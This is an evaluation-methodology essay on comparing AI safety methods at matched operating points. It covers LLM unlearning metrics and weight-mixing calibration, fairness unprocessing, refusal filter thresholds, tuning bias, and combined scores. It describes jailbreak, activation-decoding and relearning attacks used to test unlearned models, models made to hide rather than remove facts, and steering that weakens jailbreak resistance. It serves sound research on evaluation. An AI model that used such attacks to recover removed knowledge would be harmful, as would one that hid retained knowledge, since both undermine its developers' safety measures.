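### Extraction strength

Both sides of the comparison use the same metric, *extraction strength*, which measures how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can finish the answer word for word. For one question,

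extraction strength = 1 − k/n,

where n is the length of the correct answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and k is the smallest number of opening tokens from which the model produces the rest exactly. If an answer has ten tokens and the model needs the first three, the score is 0.7. A model that needs the whole answer scores 0. The average should be low on the material to forget, where it is the safety metric, and high on everything else, where it is the guardrail metric.

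Wang and colleagues chose extraction strength from five candidate metrics by attacking 24 unlearned models. They used jailbreak prompts, decoded the models' internal activations, briefly retrained the models on the forgotten text, and added random errors to the reference answers. A good metric should rank the models in much the same order before and after an attack, so they measured the correlation between each metric's scores at those two points. Extraction strength was the most reliable overall, and its advantage was clearest under retraining and decoding.

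Later tests support the choice of extraction strength. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 metrics by checking whether each could distinguish 30 models that had learned certain facts from 30 that had not, and whether its results held after the models were changed. Extraction strength was again the most reliable. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended the test to 20 metrics and scored extraction strength at 0.875 out of 1, below a new metric based on the model's internals. Extraction strength was weakest on relearning, at 0.770. Papers on new methods, including *CALIBURN* (2026), still use it.

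The metric requires an exact continuation, which is a limitation for matching because a model that can still state a fact in different words can score low. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a score on paraphrased answers.

### Gradient ascent and NPO after calibration

Wang and colleagues tested six methods on the two models with 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU to forget, for six setups in all. Before calibration, gradient ascent scored 0.00 on both the retained material and the material to forget in every setup. The other results for gradient ascent and NPO are below, with the retained score first.

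| Setup | NPO before mixing | Gradient ascent after mixing | NPO after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.75 / 0.13 | 0.74 / 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.50 / 0.09 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.69 / 0.16 | 0.70 / 0.49 | 0.78 / 0.37 |
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.21 / 0.06 | 0.43 / 0.37 | 0.44 / 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.45 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.31 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.25 | 0.41 / 0.35 |

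Gradient ascent appears to forget perfectly until it is calibrated. On Llama-2-7B with 5% of the data to forget, restoring its score on retained data to 0.78 also restores nearly all the knowledge it had removed. Wang and colleagues conclude from a similar example that NPO is the better method overall. The table is less decisive, since NPO has the lower score on the material to forget in only three of the six setups when tested on exact answers. It does better in five of the six on paraphrased answers, and they suggest that where gradient ascent does better on exact answers, it has overfitted to the original wording.

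Calibration also changed how some older methods ranked. Two variants of gradient ascent add a term to the training loss to protect other knowledge. In every Llama-2-7B setup, one of these two had the lowest exact score of the six methods on the material to forget.

### How close the match was

The calibration did not make the retained scores equal. In the Llama-2-7B setup with 10% to forget, they range from 0.70 for gradient ascent to 0.79 for RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations. Gradient ascent missed the floor of 0.745, which is 90% of the original 0.83. Across all six methods and setups, 13 of the 36 retained scores on exact answers fall below their floor. One possible cause is that the search procedure, as written, returns the last mixing factor it tried, even if that factor missed the floor.

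Some of the gaps are small enough to ignore, but others affect the comparison. When Llama-2-7B has to forget 10% of the data, gradient ascent after mixing has nearly the same retained score as NPO before mixing (0.70 and 0.69). Gradient ascent then scores 0.49 on the material to forget and NPO scores 0.16, a gap of 0.33. When both methods are mixed, the gap is only 0.12, because mixing moved NPO much further back towards the original model.

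With Phi-1.5 and 10% to forget, the mismatch helps gradient ascent, which scores 0.10 lower than NPO on the material to forget but also retains less. If both of gradient ascent's scores change linearly as it moves further towards the original, it would score 0.37 on the material to forget at NPO's retained score. That is slightly worse than NPO's 0.35, and the result is best treated as a tie. With Llama-2-7B and 5% to forget, the same correction would raise NPO's score on the material to forget from 0.11 to 0.47, still well below gradient ascent's 0.70.

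The choice of τ also matters. Wang and colleagues write that the ranking of methods on exact answers stays the same at shares of 40%, 60% and 90%, but it changes in their own results for Llama-2-7B. Gradient ascent beats NPO at 40% (0.12 against 0.19, where lower is better) and at 60% (0.16 against 0.28), but does worse at 90% (0.70 against 0.12).

This is probably a failure of matching rather than a real crossing of the curves. Mixing can only move a model back towards its original, and NPO's unmixed model already keeps 60% of the original retained score, so no permitted α can lower it to 40%. Even at the 60% level, the calibrated NPO model had a retained score of 0.64, while gradient ascent had 0.47. The unmixed NPO model, at 0.50 and 0.09, would have met the 60% floor and beaten gradient ascent on both metrics. All the methods can be matched at a given level only if that level is at least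 as high as the highest retained score among the unmixed models.

### One path among many

Mixing two sets of model weights along a straight line gives one possible trade-off curve for a method, but other training settings may give a better one. NPO, for example, has a setting that controls how strongly training protects other knowledge. On Llama-2-7B with 5% to forget, a setting of 1 gave calibrated scores of 0.78 and 0.61, and a setting of 100 gave 0.75 and 0.10. Both models meet the retention floor, but NPO seems barely to work at a setting of 1 and is one of the best methods in the study at 100.

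The settings Wang and colleagues recommend are also not the best in every setup. For one gradient ascent variant they recommend a protection weight of 2, but in the same setup a weight of 4 gave a higher retained score (0.749 versus 0.743) and a much lower score on the material to forget (0.09 versus 0.34). They tried 17 combinations of NPO's two settings but did no comparable tuning for plain gradient ascent, which has neither setting. One of the 17 combinations appears twice in the results, scoring 0.50 and 0.61 on the material to forget, which suggests that runs of the same method can differ by about 0.1.

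Calibration is therefore a substitute for a sweep only when a sweep would require too much computation. Wang and colleagues defend it on that ground, and add that the training settings they tried changed the scores too erratically to reach a chosen level. Even so, calibration compares gradient ascent followed by mixing with NPO followed by mixing. This is the right comparison for a developer willing to release a mixed model, but it is weaker evidence of which training method has the better trade-off curve.

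The models along the line may also differ in ways that the matched metric misses. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, moved models in small steps from their original weights to their unlearned ones. The models first stopped reciting text and later lost the underlying knowledge. A calibrated model that keeps 90% of its performance may be early on that path, where a word-for-word metric such as extraction strength can overstate how much it has forgotten.

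Cheng and Amiri also traced a curved path between two models unlearned using RMU with different random seeds. Forgetting and retention hardly changed along the path, but a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100, where 0 is best. So two models matched on retention can leak very different amounts of information about their training data.

### GRU at three levels of retention

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, used the same calibration to test an addition to existing unlearning methods. At each training step, GRU compares the gradient for forgetting, g, with the gradient for retaining other knowledge, h. If they conflict, meaning that their dot product g·h is negative, it replaces g with

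g − (g·h / ‖h‖²)·h,

which removes the part of the update that would damage retention.

The test used Phi-1.5 on TOFU, with models mixed to keep 85%, 90% or 95% of their original utility. Utility is a broad score that includes questions about real authors and world facts. At each level, the compared models had equal utility to two decimal places, a much closer match than in the 2024 study. The safety metric was *forget quality*, the logarithm of a p-value from a statistical test of whether the model's responses differ from those of a model trained without the unwanted material. The best possible value is zero, and the model scored −28.8 before unlearning. These are the results for forgetting 5% of the data.

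| Utility kept | Gradient ascent | With GRU | NPO | With GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 | −8.6 | −15.7 | −9.5 |
| 90% | −28.1 | −15.2 | −20.1 | −12.9 |
| 95% | −28.1 | −18.8 | −25.0 | −14.0 |

GRU improves both gradient ascent and NPO at all three levels, including when 10% of the data is to be forgotten. With GRU added, gradient ascent is slightly better than NPO at 85% but worse at 90% and 95%, a change in ranking that a comparison at a single level would have missed.

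A matched comparison can identify the better of two methods even when neither is good enough to use. No model in the table has forgotten enough to pass for one that never saw the material. The usual cutoff is a p-value of 0.05, whose logarithm is −3.0 or −1.3 depending on the base, and the best of the calibrated models scores −8.6. Before mixing, NPO with GRU did pass, at −0.9, but it had kept only 76% of the original utility.

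A ruined model's safety score depends on the metric. Unmixed gradient ascent left this model with zero utility and a forget quality of −28.1, hardly better than no unlearning, because a model with no utility left doesn't respond like one that never learned some facts. Extraction strength would give the same model a perfect score for forgetting.

### Matching saved versions and interpolated curves

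Unlearning studies from 2026 match methods in other ways. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) taught two small models facts about invented people and then made them forget some. Before the reported runs, Kaleem fixed a band of acceptable results: at most 15% accuracy on the facts to forget, at least 80% of the original accuracy on the facts to keep, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) at most 1.2 times the original. The comparison uses the earliest saved version of each model that falls inside the band, so the unlearning method itself produced every model compared, and the tester has no choice of version.

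Gradient ascent with a protective term never entered the band on either model, because its perplexity was too high by the time it had forgotten enough. RMU entered the band on the larger model only after Kaleem raised its training from 600 steps to 1,500, and never did on the smaller one. Mixing would have hidden these failures, because an α of zero always meets a retention floor and so every method gets a calibrated score, however poor. For NPO on the larger model, Kaleem relaxed the perplexity cap to 1.35 and marked those results separately.

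Two models in the same band may not have lost the same knowledge. Kaleem froze the lower layers of some models during unlearning so that they would hide the facts without removing them. These models' answers were almost indistinguishable from those of a model that had never learned the facts, but simple classifiers trained on their internal activations could tell the difference well.

*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) compares unlearning methods across whole curves. It varies each method's strength and measures the probability that the model gives to correct answers, both for facts to forget and for facts to keep. Since no two runs land on the same forgetting level, it joins each run's points with lines, reads off the probability for the facts to keep at a common set of forgetting levels, and averages over five seeds. It uses only the range that all five seeds reached, to avoid extrapolating.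 This compares the methods at many matched levels, but each method needs a full sweep of strengths for every seed.

### Unequal starting models

These procedures are simplest when every method starts from the same model. If the starting models differ, a better final score may come from a better starting model. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore divides the drop in score by the starting score. In its example, a model that scores 0.2 on the unwanted material after unlearning has a reduction of 78% if it began at 0.9, but only 50% if it began at 0.4. The paper treats the loss on other material the same way. Wybitul and colleagues, whose six models differed before unlearning, subtracted each model's starting error instead.

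Neither correction is complete. The last part of a reduction may be harder to achieve than the first, so a 50% drop from 0.4 may not be equivalent to a 50% drop from 0.9. In their pruning experiments, Blalock and colleagues found that a method did better on the change in accuracy only because it had started from a different copy of the network. Research on fair classifiers offers a stronger remedy, which is to recover the starting point from the finished model.

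### Unprocessing a constrained classifier

Classifiers that predict things like income or employment often make more errors for some groups of people than for others. One notion of fairness, called *equalised odds*, requires the true-positive and false-positive rates to be the same for every group. The simplest way to achieve this is *postprocessing*, which leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold on the model's score. For years researchers proposed more elaborate methods that change the training data or the training procedure, and reported improvements over postprocessing.

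Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors had confounded those comparisons. First, the competing methods used different underlying models, so an improvement could come from a better predictor. Second, the methods were compared at different levels of strictness. Testers usually required postprocessing to equalise the groups exactly, partly because a simple algorithm exists for that case, while the competing methods allowed some inequality and so kept more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt corrected the second error by writing postprocessing as a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, to find the best thresholds for any permitted gap between groups.

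They corrected the first with *unprocessing*, in which the tester takes a model trained to be fair, ignores the fairness constraint, and chooses each group's threshold purely for accuracy. This shows how accurate the model's underlying scores are. The tester can then reset any model's thresholds so that neither the true-positive rate nor the false-positive rate differs by more than a common limit r between any two groups.

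Here is an invented example with two models. Model A had ordinary training and model B had fairness training.

| Version | Accuracy | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A as trained | 82% | 0.30 |
| B as trained | 78% | 0.05 |
| B with its thresholds freed | 80% | 0.25 |
| A with its thresholds reset | 79% | 0.05 |

As trained, A is more accurate and B is fairer, so neither is better on both measures. Freeing B's thresholds shows that its scores are two percentage points less accurate than A's. When A is reset to B's level of fairness, it is still more accurate than B, by one percentage point.

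Cruz and Hardt did this on a large scale. They combined four standard model types with five fairness methods wherever the two were compatible, which made 20 algorithms, counting the four model types with no fairness method. They trained every algorithm 50 times on each dataset with random settings, for a total of 11,000 models in 11 scenarios based on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million rows. For each main dataset, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and traced its curve by resetting its thresholds to meet stricter and stricter limits.

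On test data, that single model's curve matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. Adjusting thresholds could therefore match every trade-off the elaborate methods achieved, and one of the stronger methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

Fairness training was still useful in some cases. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been built with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt explain that the method must have produced more accurate scores in those cases, which thresholds could then make as fair as required.

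Theory gives some reason to expect this result. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, measured by squared error, then postprocessing it is close to the best possible method under equalised odds. Counterexamples exist for other measures of error, but they did not seem to arise in Cruz and Hardt's datasets. These were all tabular, with columns such as age and education, rather than images or text, and standard methods probably do come close to the best possible scores on tabular data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found much the same on synthetic tabular data designed to protect privacy. Two of its three postprocessing methods reduced bias most reliably, though the third's results varied a good deal between datasets.

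### Applying this to safety methods

Safety researchers also make both errors when they compare two methods on different chatbots or at different levels of strictness. If a team can run both methods, it should start from the same model and match the guardrail metric. Otherwise, it should at least publish each model's results from before safety training.

A new kind of refusal training should beat a simple baseline at the same over-refusal rate before anyone credits it with a better trade-off. The baseline here, the nearest equivalent of postprocessing, is an ordinary harm classifier with an adjustable threshold, placed around the model without that training. Bosco and Srinivasan's steering defence failed a similar test, because it did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever its detector fired.

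Unprocessing itself is harder to copy because it needs a score. A refusal-trained model has something like one, the probability that its reply will open with a refusal. A tester with access to that probability could set a threshold on it to make the model stricter or more lenient. This would cover only outright refusals, not answers that leave out the dangerous details. An unlearned model has no comparable score, because its safety comes from no longer being able to write dangerous content.

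The theorem gives little assurance here because it concerns predictions about a fixed population, whereas attackers write new prompts to defeat whatever classifier they face. A score that is nearly optimal on last month's prompts may be poor on next month's. An external classifier with a threshold also gives no protection once the model's weights are public, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without it. Unlearning and refusal training may therefore be worth using on an open model even if a filter does better in a matched test.

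Weight mixing should transfer more easily, since refusal training also starts from one set of weights and ends with another. The tester needs both sets, so outsiders can't use mixing to test a commercial model. A tester who has both would still have to check that over-refusal falls steadily as the mix moves back towards the original weights, because the evidence so far comes from unlearning. If over-refusal jumps instead, as it does between some levels of a permission layer, none of the mixed models may have the over-refusal rate that the comparison needs.

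## How a chosen point or a rescaled metric favours a worse method

Many published comparisons don't test methods at matched operating points. Even in those that do, the tester decides which settings to use, how long to tune each method, how to scale the metrics and whether to merge them into one score. Any of these choices can make a worse method rank higher, even if every reported number is accurate.

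### Reporting each method at a different point

The invented filter B has a lower attack success rate than filter A at every tested over-refusal rate. Suppose one team reports A at one of its five thresholds and another team reports B at one of its five, which makes 25 possible pairs. A has the lower attack success rate in 10 of them, and in all 10 it also refuses more harmless requests than B. (The text-generating GANs owed their apparent lead over ordinary language models to the same mistake, until someone swept the temperature.)

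The mistake is harder to spot when a new method modifies an existing one. Suppose a team starts with filter A at 10% over-refusal and 18% attack success, then adds a component that halves over-refusal to 5% but raises attack success to 31%. Adjusting A's threshold without the component would also give 5% over-refusal, with 30% attack success, so adding the component is slightly worse than adjusting the threshold.

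*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies models that detect construction workers at risk of being struck. Any change that lowers a model's hazard scores reduces false alarms but misses more real hazards, just as raising the threshold does. The study therefore counts a change as an improvement only if it gives fewer false alarms than the original model does with its threshold set to catch the same share of hazards.

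Two methods can't be matched on a guardrail metric if one developer hasn't published its value. Goehausen and Sousa faced this on three parts of a benchmark where Lakera had published a main score but no false-positive rate. They set their own detector to a 1% false-positive rate and marked the affected rows. These rows don't show which detector is better, because Lakera's false-positive rate could have been 0.1%, a tenth of theirs, or 10%, ten times theirs.

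### Choosing the point after seeing the results

Comparing filters at the same over-refusal rate can still be unfair if someone picks the rate after seeing the results. Filter C beats filter B at 3% but loses at 5%, so each developer can call the rate that favours their own filter the natural budget. Both comparisons are matched, and only declaring the budget before the test would stop developers from choosing it to suit their results.

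A developer can also pick a threshold that happens to suit the test data. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, checked whether this had affected their own results. Their guard model reviews each action that an AI agent proposes and lets it run, asks the user or refuses. For actions it doesn't refuse, it computes

q = p(run) / (p(run) + p(ask)),

where p is the probability that the guard gives to each decision, and it lets the action run if q is at least a threshold τ. The over-ask rate is the share of actions that should run but trigger a question. The under-ask rate is the share of actions that need a question but run anyway.

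The headline results use τ = 0.68, the value that gave the lowest sum of the two rates on the test set itself. As a check, the researchers applied the same rule to a held-back part of the training data, which gave τ = 0.65, and fixed that value before testing.

| Test | Threshold | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.68 | 5.05% | 4.96% | 91.02% |
| Main test set | 0.65 | 4.63% | 5.12% | 91.09% |
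| Unseen email service | 0.68 | 16.49% | 7.69% | 85.35% |
| Unseen email service | 0.65 | 13.95% | 9.68% | 84.85% |

Chen, Hu and Wang conclude that their main findings don't depend on how they chose the threshold, and this is clearly right on the main test set. The most accurate rival there, Claude Opus 4.7, had an over-ask rate of 13.52% and an under-ask rate of 14.75%, which put it far behind their method at either threshold.

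One comparison on the email service does change with the threshold, the one with GPT-5.5, which had an over-ask rate of 30.93% and an under-ask rate of 7.69%. At a threshold of 0.68, the guard ties with GPT-5.5 on under-asking and beats it on over-asking, so the guard dominates. At 0.65, neither dominates. Nobody chose either threshold using the email data, so the change suggests that the result is sensitive to the threshold, not that someone picked a flattering one.

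The check probably changed something besides the threshold. On the main test set, the two error rates add up to 9.75% at 0.65 and 10.01% at 0.68, although 0.68 was supposed to give the lowest sum on that set. The check held back some of the training data, so it probably used a newly trained guard, which would explain the discrepancy. A cleaner check would apply both thresholds to the same trained guard.

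### Tuning one method more than its rivals

*SAFETY SENTRY* also shows how much a difference in preparation can matter. The guard trained on 7,767 labelled actions from the same sources as the main test set, while its rivals received only a prompt. Its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 52% before this training and 91% after it. The guard's lead in accuracy over Claude Opus 4.7 was 18.3 percentage points on the main test set but only 4.5 on the unseen email service. A company choosing between finished products can use these results directly, but they don't show that this guard's design is better than another's, because nobody trained another guard on the same data.

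Researchers who develop optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training, have met the same problem. They have claimed that several new optimisers train 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) traces part of that advantage to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. In its controlled tests, the better optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with fewer than a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports a larger gap in automatic code tuning, where one program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting file but only 2.03 times as fast as the version that the search had improved on.

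A method is also more likely to look good if the tester tries more settings of it. In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared ten unlearning methods on a model that handles images and text. They kept the best of 3 settings for gradient ascent and the best of 27 for NPO. These counts were reasonable, since they varied one quantity for gradient ascent and three for NPO, with three values for each. If one setting in ten works well for either method and the tester picks at random, the chance of finding a good one is 1 − 0.9³ = 27% with 3 tries and 1 − 0.9²⁷ = 94% with 27. The gradient ascent model they kept had lost nearly all its ability, but three learning rates are too few to show whether the method or the tuning was at fault.

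Giving every method identical settings doesn't solve the problem. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared RMU with a variant of gradient ascent under shared settings and found that one protocol could support opposite conclusions about which was better. It recommends a separate search for settings for each method. Borrowing published settings is also risky. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, notes that running a new optimiser on AdamW's settings may put it at an unfair disadvantage.

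The fairest remedy is to show how each method's expected best result improves with the number of settings tried. Suppose methods X and Y both run at 3% over-refusal. Three settings of X give attack success rates of 40%, 30% and 20%, and three settings of Y give 28%, 27% and 26%. A tester who tries some of one method's settings at random and keeps the one with the lowest rate would expect the following attack success rates.

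| Settings tried | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 26.0% |

Y is better for someone who can make only one try, and X is better for everyone else. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) plots such curves for four optimisers, with 1 to 100 tries. It scores each setting by its speed on nine training problems, giving zero for any problem where training takes more than twice the allowed time. The median score over 100 settings was 0.427 for DiLoCo and zero for NAdamW. At least half of NAdamW's settings therefore failed on all nine problems, and a tester who tried only one would probably have rejected NAdamW.

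### Scaling each metric by the methods in the table

Over-refusal and attack success can have very different ranges, so testers often rescale them before adding them up. A common formula gives the best method in the table 0 and the worst 1:

scaled value = (value − best) / (worst − best).

In this example, filter A has 10% over-refusal and 18% attack success, and filter B has 3% and 33%. The table below adds the two scaled rates for each filter, so a lower total is better. Each row includes different trivial systems in the comparison. The system that refuses everything has 100% over-refusal and no successful attacks, and the undefended model has no over-refusal and 70% attack success.

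| Trivial systems included | A's total | B's total | Lower total | One point of over-refusal counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | tie | 2.1 points of attack success |
| Refuse everything | 0.62 | 1.00 | A | 0.34 points |
| No defence | 1.00 | 0.59 | B | 5.2 points |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.50 | A | 0.70 points |

A's and B's own results are the same in every row, and nobody would deploy either trivial system, yet including one determines which method wins. The reason is in the last column. Scaling and adding gives each point of over-refusal a weight equal to the range of attack success divided by the range of over-refusal. Without trivial systems, these ranges are 15 and 7 points. With the refuse-everything system, over-refusal ranges from 3% to 100%, so A's extra seven points add little to its total. B has the lower total only if one point of over-refusal counts for more than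 15/7, or about 2.1, points of attack success.

A tester can avoid this by fixing both ends of each scale before the test. For example, over-refusal could run from zero to a declared budget of 10%, and attack success from zero to the undefended model's 70%. A then scores 1.26 and B 0.77, whatever else is in the table. The fixed scale still implies a weight, since one point of over-refusal now counts as seven points of attack success, but the weight no longer depends on who else took part. (Unlike a curved rescaling, which can reverse a hypervolume ranking, all these rescalings are linear. They change the ranking only because the tester then adds the metrics.)

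### Merging the metrics into one score

Every combined score has an exchange rate, the number of points of attack success that one point of over-refusal is worth. The rate is fixed in some formulas and depends on the operating point in others. Let u be the percentage of harmless requests the system answers and s the percentage of attacks it stops.

| Score | Exchange rate | Filter A at 10% over-refusal | Filter A at 1% over-refusal |
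|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, u + s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference, u − attack success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean, √(u·s) | s/u | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean, 2us/(u + s) | (s/u)² | 0.83 | 0.16 |

The sum and the difference always rank methods in the same order, because u − attack success equals u + s − 100. The other two formulas give more weight to whichever metric is worse. At 1% over-refusal, filter A stops only 40% of attacks, so in the harmonic mean, stopping one more point of attacks offsets about six more points of over-refusal. Both formulas give zero to a model that refuses everything, whereas the ordinary average of u and s gives it 50 out of 100. *Erase at the Core* (2026), an unlearning paper, uses a harmonic mean to choose the settings of every rival method.

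*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* picks each method's settings by the unweighted average of a forgetting score and a utility score, which measures retained ability. It computes both scores on the same data it uses for its reported results. Chen, He and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic, and they don't read much into small differences. They kept their attack tests out of the selection so that nobody could tune a method to those attacks.

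Dorna and colleagues also defend tuning on the material to be forgotten. In most machine learning, they argue, test data represents unseen cases, but unlearning has to remove a known set of items, so a developer may keep checking that set until the knowledge is gone. This argument is sound for forgetting but doesn't extend to utility, because the questions that measure utility represent everything else users will ask.

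The final score in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* averages forgetting, utility and robustness to attacks. The table adds the geometric mean of the same three numbers.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 | 0.630 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.619 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.625 |
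| Never saw the material | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.621 |
| Before unlearning | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.603 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.356 |

MIP-Editor and gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the material to keep) tie for first when ranked by the average. Gradient difference drops to third among the unlearning methods when ranked by the geometric mean. Chen, He and colleagues themselves warn that the ranking depends on the formula.

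The results for the reference models are more worrying, and a reader who saw only the averages would miss them. A model that never saw the material is the ideal result of unlearning, yet three methods have a higher average. The model before any unlearning beats three of the ten methods and is only 0.025 behind the top-scoring methods. One reason is that this model had little to forget, since it answered only 14% of the fill-in-the-blank questions in the forget set correctly.

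*CALIBURN* reports a summed shift, which is the fall in accuracy on the dangerous subject minus the fall on MMLU. Its own method lowers accuracy from 63.70% to 28.36% on biology and from 58.10% to 51.37% on MMLU, so it scores 35.34 − 6.73 = 28.61.

This sum can rank a ruined model above an untouched one. Both tests offer four answers per question, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Reducing the model to guessing would lower biology by 38.7 points and MMLU by 33.1, for a score of +5.6. In cybersecurity, where the model starts at 44.00%, the same damage would score 19.0 − 33.1 = −14.1. An untouched model scores zero, so the ruined model ranks above it in biology and far below it in cybersecurity. In the actual biology results, gradient ascent left the model near chance on both tests and scored 6.20, while NPO left it almost unchanged and scored −0.21.

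The paper's conclusion would hold without the summed score, however. The paper also reports both accuracies and sets two limits. A method must achieve at least 80% of RMU's forgetting and lose no more than 15% of its MMLU score. Gradient ascent fails the second limit. Among the methods that use no extra data, only *CALIBURN* passes both on biology. On cybersecurity SatImp passes too, but *CALIBURN* is better on both measures, with lower accuracy on the dangerous subject and a slightly higher MMLU score.

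The choice of settings for rival methods is less clear. *CALIBURN* reports the best performance from several settings of each method but doesn't define "best". Its main cybersecurity table shows a setting of a rival method, FLAT, that scores −15.37. An appendix lists another FLAT setting that made the model forget almost nothing but scores +1.73. The main table therefore shows the worse setting by the paper's own summed score. A selection rule written down beforehand would remove the doubt about how the settings were chosen.

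One such rule sets a floor on one metric and then optimises the other. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) does something close to this, looking for settings that score at least 40% on one measure and stay high on another that tracks ordinary performance. A floor prevents a very good result on one metric from making up for a ruinous result on the other, as it can when the two are added together.

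A combined score also gives no weight to any measure it leaves out. When Dorna and colleagues ranked unlearning methods on memorisation and utility alone, gradient difference came first, because it easily removes too much. They use privacy metrics partly to detect this, by checking whether a model behaves differently from one that never saw the material.

### Choosing a guardrail that the method does not hurt

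A guardrail metric is useful only if the method could plausibly damage it. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier works on steering. Eight checked that the steered model still wrote fluent text or did well on general benchmarks. Only two looked, at least in part, at closely related behaviour, such as whether a model steered to refuse less still refuses harmful requests. None tested whether that behaviour held up under attack.

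Goyal and Daumé ran the missing tests on five steering methods and four models. Here the steering was meant to reduce over-refusal, so safety became the guardrail. They measured general knowledge on MMLU, safety on plain harmful requests, and safety on 100 harmful requests combined with each of 25 jailbreak prompts. The results below are for partial orthogonalisation, which removes the part of the steering direction shared with genuine refusals. Figures are percentage-point changes from the unsteered model. The first column shows the share of alarming-sounding harmless requests that the model answers.

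| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety, plain requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +57 | −1 | −3 | −25 |
| Qwen 7B | +35 | −2 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama 3B | +28 | +2 | +1 | −9 |
| Gemma 2B | +20 | 0 | +4 | −10 |

The last column shows that steering reduced safety under jailbreaks on every model. On Llama 8B, it fell from 55% to 30%. A paper that reported only the first three columns could claim that this steering has almost no downside. Goyal and Daumé suggest that safety falls because a jailbreak prompt makes the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. Steering that makes the model answer harmless requests would then also make it answer disguised harmful ones.

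These results don't show which steering method is best, because the methods were compared at different levels of over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé tried five strengths for each method and used separate validation data to choose the one with the largest difference between harmless and harmful requests answered. The results also don't show that steering is worse than other ways of making a model more willing to answer, since another method might lose as much jailbreak resistance for the same gain in willingness. A matched comparison with jailbreak resistance as one of the metrics would test this.

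The choice of prompts within one guardrail metric can also favour a worse method. Mishra and colleagues repeated their matched comparison with the threshold set only on alarming-sounding harmless prompts, and a monitor then caught more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. But of the harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, the same monitor flagged 59% and the model refused only 4%. When the threshold was set on those prompts instead, the monitor did worse than the refusals. A developer who tested only on alarming-sounding prompts would see an improvement and miss that the false alarms had moved to jailbreak-style prompts.

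A good way to choose guardrails is to ask what would go wrong if the method worked in the crudest possible way. A method that reduces over-refusal might do so by making the model comply with everything, so it needs a jailbreak test. It helps if a critic of the method proposes some of the tests.

### When a single score is legitimate

Combining safety and over-refusal into a single score is reasonable if the tester declares the weights before the test and the weights reflect the actual harm from over-refusal and unsafe responses. A deployed system runs at one setting, so somebody has to decide how much over-refusal to accept for a given gain in safety, and a single score makes that decision explicit.

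For a filter, the costs lead to a weight directly. If a fraction p of requests is harmful, a wrongful refusal costs c₁ and a successful attack costs c₂, the expected cost per request is

(1 − p)·c₁·r + p·c₂·a,

where r is over-refusal and a is attack success. One point of over-refusal is therefore worth (1 − p)·c₁ / (p·c₂) points of attack success. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a successful attack costs 500 times as much as a wrongful refusal. The exchange rate is then 999/500, or about 2.

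Each filter should then run at the setting with the lowest weighted sum, which is 2r + a at this rate. The lowest values are 32 for B, 36 for C and 38 for A. No positive weights can put A ahead of B under this procedure, because B dominates A. The earlier calculations could favour A only because they fixed each filter at a setting that somebody else had chosen.

Researchers often weight two kinds of error equally by default, without judging how harmful each one is. *SAFETY SENTRY* suggests a threshold for each of three services by minimising the unweighted sum of over-asking and under-asking. The threshold is 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a support-ticket system, but both are chosen with the same weights, so letting an agent change a stored password without asking counts the same as letting it edit a ticket. The paper also gives thresholds that keep one of the two error rates at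 or below 5%, which suit a company that knows which error it can't tolerate.

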